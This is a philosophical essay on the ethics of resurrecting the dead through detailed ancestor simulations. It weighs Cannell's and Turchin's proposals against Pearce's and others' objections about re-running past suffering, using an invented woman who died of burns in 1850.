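# Re-running past suffering to recreate the dead

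## How a simulation of the past is supposed to bring back the dead

Resurrection by simulation is a proposal for bringing dead people back to life with computers. Its supporters expect that some future civilization will have enough computing power to model past human beings in detail, including their brains, and to run the model until it reproduces the minds of people who died long ago. Those minds could then go on living. Nobody can do this today, but people already debate whether it would be moral, because most past lives contained a good deal of pain, and a model accurate enough to recreate the person might recreate the pain as well.

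The Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov hoped for a technological resurrection before computers existed. An article in The New Atlantis describes a later version by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought a powerful enough supercomputer might recover Isaac Newton from a copy of the *Principia* and whatever faint disturbances Newton's speech had left in the air. The physicist Frank Tipler proposed that a computer at the end of a collapsing universe would simulate every possible human being, and therefore everyone who had actually lived. The designs relevant here are less ambitious and would use the evidence people left behind to recreate only those who actually lived.

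An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of past people and their world, detailed enough that the simulated people may be conscious. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) used the term for a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind. Let p be the fraction of civilizations at our level that survive to technological maturity, i the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilization runs. If a simulated history holds about as many people as a real one, the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is piN / (piN + 1). If one civilization in a thousand survives, one survivor in a thousand is interested, and each of these runs a billion simulations, then piN is 1,000 and 99.9% of such people are simulated. Since N could be enormous, Bostrom concludes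 that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations reach maturity, almost no mature civilizations want to run ancestor simulations, or we almost certainly live in one.

He has reasons for thinking N could be enormous. He estimates that simulating a hundred billion people, each living fifty years with a brain that performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second, would take roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. (His own factors multiply out to about ten times that.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations a second, so it could finish in a small fraction of a second. Simulating the world around the people adds little, because it needs only enough detail to keep them from noticing anything odd. The simulators can leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in the microscopic world when somebody looks through a microscope.

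A resurrection simulation is an ancestor simulation meant to recover the minds of the dead and give them further life. It has to contain the particular people who died, which is stricter than what Bostrom's argument requires. His argument needs only many people like our ancestors, so an invented nineteenth century would work as well as the real one.

### Two assumptions

Every version of the plan assumes that a simulated mind can be conscious. Bostrom calls the underlying idea substrate-independence, the view that experience depends on the right computational structure, which silicon can carry as well as neurons can. He assumes only that a program that copied the workings of a human brain in fine detail, perhaps down to individual synapses, would have experiences, not that anything that behaves like a person has them. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* gives the example of a detailed digital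 copy of you that puts a virtual hand on a virtual stove, processes the signals of a burning hand and cries out. If the assumption is right, the copy feels pain, just as you would.

The plan also assumes that a close enough copy counts as the person who died. In his LessWrong post *Resurrection through simulation* (2012), Jacob Cannell takes what he calls a patternist view, in which a person is a pattern of information and whoever recreates the pattern recreates the person. Alexey Turchin, in *You Only Live Twice*, proposes that if I could not discover from my own experience whether I am the original or the copy, then the copy is me. Turchin and Chernyakov's *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead* distinguishes how similar two minds are, which could in principle be measured, from whether my exact copy would be *me*, which nobody currently knows how to measure.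 It lists the question of identity, along with the nature of consciousness, among the uncertainties on which any technological resurrection rests. Fidelity, the degree to which a recreated mind matches the mind of the person who died, concerns only similarity.

The moral debate assumes that simulated brains can feel and that a copy of a person is that person, though philosophers dispute both assumptions. If simulated brains feel nothing, re-running a past life hurts nobody, and nobody enjoys the simulated heaven that follows. If a copy is not the original person, the dead stay dead and the simulation creates someone new who goes through the same suffering.

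### Cannell's constrained history

Cannell would simulate a stretch of the Earth's history, running it forward while forcing it to agree with all the evidence historians have recovered. He expects most of that evidence to come from scanned brains and the future internet. Where there is no evidence, the simulation fills in details such as what people did on unrecorded afternoons and what they were thinking. He holds that the simulation brings back the real people to the extent that it retraces the real history, including their thoughts, memories and emotions.

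Simulators could use trial and error to force a life to agree with the evidence. *Resurrection is merely a technical challenge*, an essay on the blog Splitting Infinity, describes the process for one person. The simulators run the life and watch for where it departs from the record. If the simulated person chooses the wrong college, the simulators adjust some parameters and try again. A simulation that reproduced one of the person's social media posts word for word, at the right moment, would be strong evidence that they had found the right mind. The essay adds that they must avoid overfitting, which here would mean tuning the simulation until it matches the recorded events without getting the rest of the person right. If simulated people are conscious, someone lives through each failed run before the simulators discard it.

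One obvious objection is that chaos prevents forecasters from predicting the weather more than a few weeks ahead, so simulating a century of human affairs seems hopeless. Cannell replies that forecasters are trying to predict an unknown future, while the simulator already knows some of what happened and only needs to find likely paths through those known points. This is a fair reply if the aim is to match the evidence. It does not show that the simulated path is the one history took, because many different sequences of events fit the same records.

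Cannell accepts that because he thinks identity is a matter of degree. He argues that if recreating a specific historical person is better than inventing someone, then recreating a somewhat historical person is also better, and the closer the better. One commenter under the post, who knows about a page's worth of facts about his grandfather, asks only that the recreated man be consistent with the surviving evidence. Another warns that a recreated father would differ somewhat from the real one and a grandfather more so, and that the family might never be able to tell. Recreations of people who lived more recently would be more accurate, and Cannell expects them to become exact for anyone whose preserved brain the simulators can scan.

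### Turchin's procedure

Turchin starts from much the same idea and lays it out in steps. A powerful AI first gathers everything that bears on the past: texts, photographs, video, living people's memories, brain scans, and DNA, which future archaeologists might extract from graves, old furniture, paper or even soil. It picks a starting date, perhaps around 3000 BC, when writing appeared, or as late as 1900. Then it runs the simulation from known initial conditions and steers it toward known outcomes, so that Homer, in Turchin's example, writes the *Iliad*. People who left almost no trace become "non-player characters", like the background figures in a video game, or receive traits at random.

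When someone dies in the simulation, the AI records the state of their mind. By the end, it has approximate models of most people in the simulated history, as they were at death. It then moves these minds into a second simulation, the afterlife, where they may wake in surroundings that match their religious expectations. They gradually learn where they are, and the AI slowly improves their minds so they can cope with the new world. Turchin thinks a civilization able to use all of its star's energy could do this.

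Gaps in the record are the weak point, and Turchin proposes an unusual remedy. Suppose the evidence shows only that a dead man was called John S., and that the S stood for Smith or Simpson. The AI uses a random quantum event to choose between them. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so the AI recreates Smith in half the branches and Simpson in the other half. If our John was Smith, he is missing from half of our branches. But there should also be a world exactly like ours except that its John was Simpson, and the AI there makes the same kind of random choice. The Smiths it creates make up for the ones missing from our branches, so across both worlds each man exists in the same share of branches as before.

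The remedy depends on the existence of some kind of multiverse. Turchin grants that without one, John's friends would get a man who satisfies them but is an imperfect copy of John.

### Why the method needs whole lives

Turchin also considers building the finished mind directly, without simulating the decades of life that formed it. An AI could adjust a general model of a human being until it behaved like the dead person, but he expects the result to be rough, something like a very advanced chatbot. Or it could extrapolate from the person's writings, as a language model continues a text. That requires a lot of recorded material, and most people who died before the twentieth century left very little. A simulated upbringing can make up for some of the missing data. The simulation starts with the person's genes and early surroundings and must reproduce their known letters and deeds, while the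 simulated life in between supplies the rest.

Turchin takes a further reason from an objection by a commenter, MakoYass. People's traits are products of the lives they have led, so an AI that chose each trait independently at random would mostly produce people who could not have existed, with inconsistent memories and skills they had never practised. Turchin therefore randomises the life rather than the mind. For example, John grows up with the surname Smith or Simpson, chosen at random, and the name affects everything that happens to him.

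To simulate one person, the AI also has to simulate parts of the lives of the hundreds or thousands of people who dealt with that person. Most of this work is wasted if the goal is to recreate only one person, whereas recreating everyone takes less computation per brain. Evidence is also more useful when recreating everyone, because the AI can use proof that a town once had a tower to infer something about the mind of every citizen who walked past it. The AI also cannot easily improve one person's life without affecting others. As a commenter on Cannell's post observes, each person's history is bound up with everyone else's, and large changes would produce largely different people. A project to recreate one person therefore tends to grow into a simulation of all of humanity, including its suffering.

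### A woman who died in 1850

In an invented example, a woman dies of burns in 1850, three days after her dress catches fire at the hearth. The only traces of her that survive are two letters to her sister and a parish register entry giving her name, age and cause of death.

If two letters of ordinary length are all that survives of a woman's writing, they hold perhaps fifty thousand bits of text. Moravec, in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), estimated that a human brain would take up to 10^15 bits to encode, and 10^18 with a body and immediate surroundings. A commenter on the LessWrong post *resurrecting all humans ever lived as a technical problem* gives a much lower figure, roughly 10^11 bits to specify a mind to within its normal day-to-day variation. Even by that estimate, the letters hold only about one part in two million of the information needed. The same commenter thinks the information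 about people of the distant past is most likely gone for good. DNA from her grave would help, as would any knowledge of her village, since people who share a language and a place have much in common. But a vast number of possible women would still fit the record, and the simulation would return one of them, who might not be her.

Suppose the AI goes ahead. It gives a simulated infant the DNA from the grave, along with parents, neighbours and a parish church. As she grows up, she has to learn to write, and on two particular days she has to write those two letters word for word. If she does not, the AI goes back, changes something and tries again.

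Her life in the simulation has to fit the letters and the parish entry, which records how she died. The AI cannot leave out the fire, because that would make the register false, along with the memories of the sister who nursed her and the curate who wrote the entry. In the simulated 1850, her dress catches fire. Signals from the burned skin reach a simulated brain, as they did from the virtual stove, and if simulated minds are conscious, she feels the burns for three days. Then she dies, the AI records her mind, including her memory of the fire, and she wakes in the afterlife.

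A re-run is a simulation in which someone lives a past life again and feels it. In a re-run, the woman who wrote the letters goes through not only the fire but also whatever hurt her earlier, such as a hungry winter or a difficult birth, which helped make her who she was. Her sister grieves again too. If the simulated history goes wrong soon after the funeral, so that the sister fails to write a letter that historians have, the AI may have to go back to before the fire and let it happen again. Turchin would have the AI skip the worst of the woman's suffering, such as dying in flames (his own example), and write in only its effects. Cannell's design has no such step.

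Her case raises the question of whether anyone may knowingly cause such pain again for the sake of the life that would follow it. But a civilization that could let the woman of 1850 live again in better conditions might owe it to her. *righting past wrongs by recovering past lives via simulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how its author at first doubted that written traces could yield a close enough copy of anybody, but kept thinking about letting people who had known mostly tragedy live again in conditions that favour a fulfilled life.

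## The case against simulating past lives again

The philosopher David Pearce argues on his website, HedWeb, that no civilization able to re-run the past would want to. This is part of his larger proposal to abolish the biological basis of suffering. He predicts that once suffering has gone, nobody will bring it back. Objection 35 in his list of objections and replies disputes this prediction on the basis of Bostrom's argument, because descendants who ran ancestor simulations would bring back all the suffering of history.

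Pearce doubts that simulated people would feel anything, just as a simulated hurricane isn't wet. But if they did, he argues, a faithful simulation of human history would recreate the suffering of Auschwitz, slavery, torture and child abuse. People may well expect their descendants to run something with a name as harmless as "ancestor simulation", but few would expect them to recreate these atrocities. Pearce writes that we would lock up a man who planned a terrorist attack and called it an ancestor simulation, and would certainly not give him a research grant. Since such simulations would take few resources to run, their makers might also repeat each atrocity an enormous number of times. Bostrom's argument that we may be simulated depends on those large numbers, so the more likely it is that we are simulated, the more suffering the simulators are responsible for.

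Describing the act this way makes its harm clear, but does not show that the harm is too great to justify it. People who work to prevent human extinction are also ensuring that there will be more rape and torture, and most of us think they should carry on. But they expect future crimes without choosing any of them, whereas Cannell's simulators would know the crimes in advance and steer the simulation towards them. If a simulated guard spares a prisoner whom the real guard shot, the simulators have to rerun the simulation until he shoots.

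Bostrom himself speculates that advanced civilizations might all come to recognise an ethical prohibition on ancestor simulations because of the suffering inside them. He is not convinced, because it is not clear to him that creating a human race is immoral, and we tend to think the existence of our own is very valuable. In *Innocence Lost*, the philosopher Barry Dainton (2002) goes further. He says that human misery adds up to an immense total, but so does human happiness, and most people are glad to have existed. The people in an ancestor simulation would feel the same way, so it might even be wrong not to create them.

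Pearce replies that our satisfaction with life is partly an inherited bias in favour of whatever already exists. We judge differently when we have a choice. We look after children with genetic diseases but do not set out to create more of them, and nobody would choose to recreate their last toothache. He adds that the same computers could run much happier worlds, so it is not enough for a simulated history to be better than nothing.

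These are good replies to someone who wants to create more human lives and does not mind whose lives they are. They are weaker against someone who wants to bring back the dead, because a happier world full of new people would not contain the woman who died of burns in 1850.

Samantha Atkins (2001) made a similar distinction on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, when Bostrom's argument first went online. She compared an ancestor simulation to an overly complex snow globe on a posthuman's desk, pointless and even cruel to the people inside. But she thought it much more likely that early posthumans would bring some of the dead into the future and let them design new lives for themselves. She did not say how they would do this, and if Cannell and Turchin are right about the method, the resurrection she hoped for requires the kind of simulation she called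 cruel.

### Empathy and enforcement

Pearce bases his prediction on the view that failing to appreciate what others feel is an intellectual limitation as well as a moral one. IQ tests do not measure this limitation, but he expects beings who rewrite their own code to overcome it as they grow smarter. He finds it inconceivable that beings with any inkling of what it is like to be burned as a witch, or to spend a whole life in a veal crate, would create such experiences again.

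The argument assumes that anyone who understands pain will refuse to cause it, which is doubtful. A skilled torturer understands pain well. Pearce could answer that the torturer knows it only from the outside, and that anyone who felt the victim's pain as vividly as their own would stop. But a surgeon operating before anaesthetics could have felt every cut as the patient did and still carried on for the patient's sake. Posthumans with perfect empathy would know how the fire felt to the woman of 1850, but they would also know how much she wanted to live. Their empathy would keep them from re-running her life out of curiosity or for fun, but it might not keep them from re-running it to help her.

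Another response to Pearce is that posthuman motives are as far beyond us as ours are beyond beetles, so we cannot say what posthumans would refuse to do. He answers that the ancestor simulation is an idea of early twenty-first-century humans, who think more advanced versions of themselves might enjoy it. If we know nothing about posthuman motives, we have no particular reason to expect ancestor simulations, and their probability looks tiny given the immense number of other things posthumans could do. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats our ignorance as support for the idea that we are simulated, but if posthuman motives are unknowable, Pearce cannot claim to know that posthumans would be kind.

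Bostrom also points out that if each interested civilization runs a vast number of simulations, simulated people will be in the minority only if interested civilizations are correspondingly rare. If only one surviving civilization in a hundred thousand is interested, instead of the one in a thousand in the earlier example, about 91% of people with experiences like ours are still simulated. The share falls below 10% only if about one in ten million or fewer is interested. Bostrom therefore thinks that a shared moral view would not be enough, and that civilizations would also need to be able to enforce a ban.

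Rick Searle (2013) argues in *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe* that the societies that last would be able to enforce a ban on ancestor simulations. He thinks a society that cannot stop rogue members from running them cannot control its other dangerous technologies either, and will probably destroy itself. But a simulation hurts only the people inside it, whereas a home-made pathogen threatens everybody. Plenty of governments have survived while failing to stop cruelty in private.

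### Pain, deception and use

Even if somebody would run such a simulation, doing so might be wrong. Critics object that the simulated people suffer, and that the simulators deceive them and use them for their own ends. All three objections apply if the simulators are historians or thrill-seekers. It is less clear which still apply if the simulators are trying to benefit the people they simulate.

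Simulating a past life again would repeat its pain. In *Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that tortures simulated humans with working simulated brains to learn how people react. He says this is morally horrific if the simulated humans are conscious. He thinks they would be, and that they would therefore matter as much as we do. He asks anyone who thinks they matter less to suppose that we are simulated ourselves. Our simulators would then have no more right to kill five of us to save one of themselves than we would have to do the same to people we simulate.

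Chalmers's view also counts against discarding runs. In the Future of Life Institute interview *David Chalmers on Reality, Virtual Worlds and the Problems of Philosophy*, he says we should not indiscriminately create conscious simulated beings and turn them off. Simulators who delete a man because he chose a different college from the person they want to recreate do have a reason, but the man would be unlikely to accept it.

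Research ethics gives a more detailed standard. In *Historical Simulations* (2006), Peter Jenkins lists the ethics of clinical research among his topics and expects a future society to overcome any ethical and legal obstacles to simulating history. Searle is much less optimistic. He applies the criteria that American committees use for research on live animals. The research must be able to yield new information, teach something that no alternative could, and produce important knowledge, and the animals must be treated humanely. Searle thinks an ancestor simulation would probably meet only the first requirement. He says that someone who wants to experience the Battle of Gettysburg can bring their own capacity for pain, but the simulated soldiers do not need to feel a limb being sawn off.

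A simulation meant to resurrect a soldier more easily meets the requirement that no alternative exists than one made for visitors to Gettysburg. A soldier who only behaves as if he were in pain is enough for a visitor, but may not be enough to recover the original soldier's mind. If a re-run is the only way to recover it, there is no alternative. The simulation would also have to be justified by its benefit to the soldier instead of by important knowledge. Doctors consider whether a procedure benefits the patient, but animal research committees don't ask whether an experiment benefits the animal. Humane treatment is still a problem, because no committee would call three days of untreated burns humane.

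The complaint that simulators use the people they simulate mostly disappears when the simulated person is the one who benefits. Jenkins expects historical simulations to stop at a simulated date of around 2050, about when he thinks the technology to make them first became widespread, to avoid simulations within simulations. The people inside get only the life they had, unless their makers arrange something further. The woman of 1850 is supposed to get an afterlife. But if the simulators need forty attempts to produce her two letters, thirty-nine women live through the hungry winters, and some of them through the fire, so that the fortieth can match the record. The simulators are using those thirty-nine. They could give each of them an afterlife too, but they would then have forty similar women, thirty-nine of them by-products of the search.

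Deception also remains a problem, and the aim of recreating the dead makes it harder to avoid. Dainton notes that anyone who creates an ancestor simulation deceives billions of people for thousands of years of their experience. He contrasts this with someone worn out by a twenty-second-century job who spends a couple of days' holiday in a simulated England during the Napoleonic wars, believing throughout that he belongs there. That seems harmless because he chose it, but the woman of 1850 did not choose to be simulated. Her simulators cannot tell her the truth, because if she knew she was in a simulation, she would write different letters from the original's.

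Dainton allows that simulators might think the deception too small a wrong to outweigh the gift of existence. *Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis*, an essay on whether our simulators could be good, similarly suggests that a relatively modest justification might excuse them for not telling us. I think that is right about the false belief alone, but the deception also makes the suffering worse, because the simulators have to withhold knowledge that would comfort the woman. If she knew that she would wake up healthy and see her sister again, the burns would hurt as much, but she would not fear dying or grieve at leaving her family.

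A related worry is about her freedom. Dainton thinks simulated lives can be as worthwhile as ordinary ones if the people in them make their own decisions and share their world with others. He contrasts these with pre-programmed lives, in which people only seem to choose. A re-run is somewhere in between, because the woman decides what to write to her sister, but the simulators keep the run only if she decides on the recorded words.

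### What our own suffering is evidence of

Pearce finishes by calling the existence of suffering "strong presumptive evidence" that our descendants will never run ancestor simulations with conscious people in them. He may mean that a history as bad as ours gives them a strong reason not to repeat it, which would restate his moral argument. But one can also read the claim as an inference about whether we live in a simulation. If benevolent successors ran many simulations, we might expect to find ourselves in a pleasant one, and we do not.

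Christophe Facal (2024) defends an argument of this second kind. He holds that the evil in the world makes it less likely that we are simulated, because moral concern has expanded over time and simulators would most probably regard us as moral subjects. Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, argues that if we are simulated, everything bad in the world would seem to reflect our simulators' cruelty or callous disregard. Simulators trying to resurrect us would be an exception. They might hate the pain but allow it because they saw no other way to get us back.

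A commenter on LessWrong who debated this with Turchin thought that even these simulators were unlikely. A friendly AI with enough resources to bring back all 110 billion of the dead would surely have a lot left over. It would use much of the surplus to create new happy people, whose worlds would need fewer resources to run than ours. Most of the people it simulated would then live in bliss. The commenter concluded that, since we don't live in bliss, we should think it less likely that a friendly AI is simulating us.

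Suppose a benevolent civilization re-runs history once and also creates a hundred times as many happy people as ever lived. Counting the original history, 2 in every 102 people live in a world like ours, so a randomly chosen person has about a 2% chance of being here. If our successors simulate nobody and no further people are born, the chance is 100%. Finding ourselves here therefore favours the empty future by about 50 to 1. If the civilization creates the happy people but doesn't re-run history, the chance of being here falls to 1 in 101, or about 1%.

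So our suffering is evidence against a future with vast numbers of happy people, whether or not that future includes re-runs. In such a future, re-runs would make it more likely that we would find ourselves here. Turchin replied to the commenter that the reasoning was a variant of the doomsday argument, which uses our early place in history as evidence that few people will come after us. That seems correct, so the inference provides very little evidence about whether benevolent successors would re-run the past.

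The calculation also assumes that we should count the happy people as people we might have been. Bostrom (2025) says in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that it is less clear that a principle of indifference applies across very different experiences. If we count only people who seem to be living in the early twenty-first century, we exclude the happy people and are left with the original history and its re-runs. A faithful re-run contains the same pain as the original, so we cannot use the pain to tell which of them we are in. We could do so only if we already knew that benevolent simulators would never allow that pain, which is what Pearce was trying to establish.

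Pain would be better evidence against a simulation that left out the worst of it. Bostrom's original paper mentions simulators who skip parts of people's lives and give them false memories of the missing time. All remembered suffering might then be an illusion, though he notes that you can take this seriously only when you are not suffering. Turchin told the commenter that he had never been in intense pain, so he could be in a simulation that blocks it. The commenter pointed to women with endometriosis who had written that their pain made them want to die. Turchin answered that an unconscious simulated figure could send the same messages. If he is right, other people's reports don't help, and only someone in agony has good evidence against being in his kind of simulation. Her pain would not be evidence against being in Cannell's, where she would feel all of it.

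## The case for accepting the pain as the price of an afterlife

Cannell agrees with Pearce that a faithful simulation would bring back the suffering of the past, and he would run one anyway. He gives his reasons in a few lines of *Resurrection through simulation*. Set out in steps, they are roughly these:

1. Human beings suffer a great deal, yet very few of them would rather not exist.
2. A re-run repeats only a finite amount of suffering.
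3. The recreated person can then have an afterlife of tremendous joy, so long that the earlier suffering is small beside it.
4. People do not value everyone equally. They care most about themselves, then about their families, then about people they have known, and less and less about people further away.
5. It can therefore be better to recreate a particular person who suffers first than to create a stranger who never suffers.

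Cannell uses the claims about suffering and joy to argue that a re-run is good for the person who lives it. To answer Pearce's point that the same computers could run happier lives instead, he also needs the claim about particular people. He thinks that claim matters most for lost loved ones, and he expects many other historical people to be recreated along with them. He also suggests that earlier suffering might make the later joy feel greater, though he calls this speculative.

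### Wanting to exist and wanting to suffer again

Most people would probably rather have lived than not, but that is a judgment about a whole life. The woman of 1850 might have been glad of hers because of her sister and her good years, despite the fire, but that doesn't mean she would go through the fire again.

People also care much less about pain once it is over. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a patient wakes in hospital unable to remember whether he had a painful ten-hour operation yesterday or is due for a painful one-hour operation later today. He hopes he has had the long one, even though that would mean more pain in his life overall. People who look back on a hard life and call it worthwhile are like the patient whose operation is over, but a re-run would mean they had the suffering ahead of them again.

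Cannell remarks that evolution weeds out people who would rather not exist. That helps explain why so many people prefer to exist, but it also supports Pearce's complaint that our satisfaction with life is partly an inherited bias.

A commenter under Cannell's post offers him a more useful argument, saying they would prefer not to suffer but are ready to endure a certain amount of suffering to stay alive. Patients make the same choice about future pain when they agree to a painful treatment, but they accept some pains and refuse others. Turchin writes that anyone who wants an exact immortal copy must go through all the suffering of their life again, and that not everybody will share this *amor fati*, or love of one's fate, even with paradise at the end.

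Some people preferred not to exist, including those who killed themselves or grew tired of life. Turchin thinks a future civilization could solve most of their problems, such as unrequited love, humiliation or intense pain. In extreme cases, it could split the person into two personalities and switch off the one that wanted to die. If people had said beforehand that they did not want to be simulated, unconscious figures could play their parts in other people's lives.

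Most of this help would come too late. A man who drowned himself in 1850 would have to despair and drown again before anybody could cure his despair. The simulators also couldn't consult his wishes beforehand, because nobody in 1850 left instructions about being simulated.

Turchin also thinks that simulators should not always take a refusal literally. In his 2019 talk to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, he mentions people who would rather blow up their brains with dynamite than risk a hostile AI reviving and torturing them. He calls the fear legitimate but argues that refusing friendly resurrections only makes it more likely that any resurrection they do get will be hostile, so simulators should consider what they would have wanted had they understood this. This may be a reasonable answer to people who fear hostile AI, but it doesn't address the objection of someone who refuses because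 they cannot face their own life a second time.

### A short pain and a long afterlife

If the woman of 1850 gets a million years of afterlife, her three days of burns are about one part in 120 million of that time. On any view that simply adds up good and bad days, she seems far better off with both the burns and the afterlife than with neither. Some philosophers, however, deny that happiness can make up for agony at all.

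If the afterlife never ends, any finite amount of pain is negligible beside the happiness that follows. This seems to strengthen the case for accepting the pain, but it would also justify far more of it. Simulators could burn the woman a thousand times, or prolong the three days to three centuries, and the total would still be infinite, so they would have no reason to look for a gentler method. An endless life for a newly invented person would also contain infinite happiness, so totals alone would give no reason to prefer either person.

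If the afterlife is very long but finite, the pain still matters, so creating the newcomer is slightly better than recreating the woman. A longer afterlife makes the re-run more worthwhile for the woman, but never makes recreating her better than creating the newcomer, who could have an afterlife just as long. Cannell therefore has to rely on the value of bringing back particular people.

One commenter under his post said that even if the joy outweighed the suffering, it would be better to create new kinds of people who need not suffer at all. The commenter argued that either kind of mind would be new to whoever made it, and that one just happens to resemble somebody who once existed. A defender of the plan replied that he would rather share an afterlife with his grandparents than with better people somebody else had designed.

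Another defender's reply depends less on what the living want. People already treat the wishes of the dead as if they matter. They do things because a dead friend would have wanted them, and they think it wrong to ruin a dead person's reputation. A wish to go on living could matter in the same way, which would give the woman of 1850 a claim that an invented person lacks, though the same reasoning would also give weight to her wish not to burn.

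Turchin points out that society cares for disabled and terminally ill people, although it would be much cheaper to pay surrogate mothers to bear healthy children. He is right that we do not treat people as replaceable. But caring for a sick person usually relieves their pain, whereas a re-run causes pain to someone who was no longer feeling any.

Cannell ranks people by closeness and counts the extra value of a loved one in favour of the afterlife, but he does not count it against the re-run. Somebody who loves his grandfather more than a stranger is happier to have him back, but he should also be more reluctant to see him hurt. Nobody alive knew the woman of 1850, so on Cannell's ranking she is worth little more than an invented stranger. She may be in the simulation mainly because the simulators cannot recreate somebody else's great-grandmother without her.

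### The duty to the dead

Cannell argues about what would be good, but an older argument, made by Fedorov, holds that the living owe the dead their lives back. Fedorov was a devout Orthodox Christian who worked as a librarian in Moscow. His friends published his main work, *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, in 1906, three years after he died. The common task was to defeat death. People would learn to stop dying and then use science to resurrect their ancestors, and the effort would absorb the energy they spent fighting each other. Fedorov believed that God intended people to do this themselves, and that accepting death as natural meant abandoning their duty to their fathers.

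Fedorov imagined reassembling the bodies of the dead from their scattered particles. The dead would not have to relive their lives, so the duty to resurrect them did not require anyone to hurt them. Turchin accepts this duty but proposes a different method. He says in his talk that Fedorov thought the key was to preserve the same atoms, whereas we now think it is probably information about the wiring of the brain. Turchin's simulation is meant to recover that information by re-running past lives, which would repeat much of the pain in them.

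Turchin then extends the duty by induction, with each case leading to the next. If I resurrect one woman, she will be lonely, and she will have the same duty to her parents and other dead relatives that I had to her. So they should return too, and then their parents, until everyone who has ever lived is back, and maybe the animals as well.

Few of us feel we owe anything to a particular stranger who lived a thousand generations, or about 25,000 years, ago. Turchin's argument does not require us to, since each person in the chain owes something only to the people they were close to. But somebody else's obligation does not automatically become mine. If my father comes back and wants his own father back, the obligation is his, even if I have the computer that could do it. I might help him meet it, as I would help a friend pay a debt, but I would be much less willing if that meant hurting a third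 person who had not agreed to it.

Duties to parents would also leave out a girl who died at six, because she has no descendants. Turchin's list of personal bonds includes children, spouses and friends, so her parents could ask for her once they had been resurrected. Whole families are harder to reach. *Follow-up to "Can an Echo Become a Voice Again?"*, a 2026 essay, describes resurrection as a duty that each generation could inherit, much as Confucians inherit obligations to their ancestors and Mormons perform ordinances for dead relatives. It concedes that families destroyed by genocide have no descendants to act for them, and would leave their resurrection to states and charities. Turchin's induction could still reach such a family through a distant common ancestor, up one line of descent and down another, but only if everybody along the way asked for the next person.

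A commenter under Cannell's post predicts a similar chain. The first people to become immortal will revive the loved ones who died just before immortality arrived. Those people will then revive the loved ones they had lost a little earlier, and so on until most of humanity is back. This prediction is a plausible guess about what people will want, but it does not show that they should have it.

It also seems to assume that people can revive the dead one generation at a time, which Cannell's method does not allow. To recreate my father, the simulators have to re-run his childhood, and his parents have to go through their own illnesses and losses again. By the time he wakes up and asks for his mother, she has already suffered a second time. If nobody saved a copy of her mind, she would have to suffer once more before he could see her.

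Simulators who make a woman relive her death for her son's sake owe her an afterlife because of what they did to her, whoever her relatives are. This is a better reason for bringing everyone back than the one Turchin offers. But the simulators have this obligation only if they run the simulation, so it gives them no reason to run it.

A duty to benefit one's parents does not normally permit hurting them badly without asking. The closest exception is a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient because waiting would kill him. But waiting a thousand years would leave the woman of 1850 no worse off, provided somebody keeps her letters and the DNA from her grave. A descendant who felt bound to bring her back could save this evidence and wait for a gentler method. The duty could require a painful re-run only if no gentler method was ever likely to come, and even then Turchin would leave the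 fire out of the re-run.

### Rescuing others in the hope of rescue

Another commenter under Cannell's post argues from self-interest that those who create minds in the future will want to rescue people from the past, so that they can reasonably expect somebody to rescue them. They will hope the right answer to "should I rescue people or create new people?" is to rescue people, because their own return may depend on others giving the same answer.

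State pensions work similarly, with each generation supporting the one before and trusting the next to do the same. But in the forecast from the same thread, the people who start the revivals are already immortal and, barring accidents, will never need reviving themselves. Those they revive died before they could run a simulation for anyone else.

*Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin*, a LessWrong post from 2015, avoids this difficulty by supposing that whoever builds the simulations might be living in one. The post draws on Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you also to take an open box containing a thousand dollars. One-boxers take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always get the million, while two-boxers take both, because the million is already there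 or it isn't.

According to the post, building simulations in which people die and go on to a long, pleasant afterlife is rather like taking one box in Newcomb's problem. If our civilization builds them, it becomes more likely that an earlier civilization did too and that we are living in one of its simulations. In an example with made-up figures, a woman's confidence that she is simulated rises from 4% when fundraising for the simulations begins to 20% during construction and 50% once they are running. Even two-boxers should become somewhat more confident that they are simulated, because they know that some one-boxers will want to build such simulations.

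One critic in the comments replied that wanting something can make it more likely to happen but cannot make it already true. The same critic warned that if many people set out to build heavens, some will build hells. The first objection is the usual two-boxer's complaint, and it is a good one against anyone who thinks building a heaven could cause them to be in one. It is weaker against treating our own behaviour as evidence of what other civilizations do.

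But even if the reasoning works, it does not favour resurrection. The post says that the simulations need not contain anyone who has lived before. They need people who cannot tell their situation from ours, so those people must get burned, fall ill and lose their children as we do. Creating happy people instead would not help, because we already know that we are not among them. The argument therefore supports creating new people who suffer, partly to reassure their creators, which is harder to defend than re-running a woman's life to get her back.

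Anyone who hopes to be rescued by this method must also accept a re-run of their own life. That is easy to accept if the worst pain you remember is a toothache. The woman of 1850 would be agreeing to three days of burns, and most of the people deciding for her will have had much easier lives.

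## The case for bringing back past sufferers to compensate them

In Cannell's ranking, the reasons for recreating someone are strongest if somebody still loves them. Another argument is that the people who fared worst, such as those who died young or whose lives were mostly pain, should get another life for their own sake, even if nobody alive misses them.

The Effective Altruism Forum post on righting past wrongs is by a writer who is normally a total utilitarian and would judge the future by its total happiness, no matter whose it was. But the writer also has a strong intuition that anyone who died early from murder or disease, or who lived mostly in misery, should have a second chance.

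The author came to think that recreating the dead might be feasible partly because a rich civilization could make many slightly different minds that all fit the evidence, one of which would probably be close to the dead person. For people who leave as many chats, photographs and records of online activity as we do today, the author guesses that between a thousand and a million of these minds would be enough, but admits that the figure is completely made up. The attempt would succeed if the dead person, after a very thorough examination, would probably have recognised themselves in one of them.

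Picking the right copy out of a million would supply only about 20 bits of information, while the lower estimate for the woman of 1850 was roughly 10^11 bits for a mind. Almost all of the information would still have to come from surviving evidence. A commenter under the post points out that a pack of cards has 8 × 10^67 possible orders (about 226 bits), asks how many workable networks 82 billion neurons could form, and adds that nobody could tell which copy was correct.

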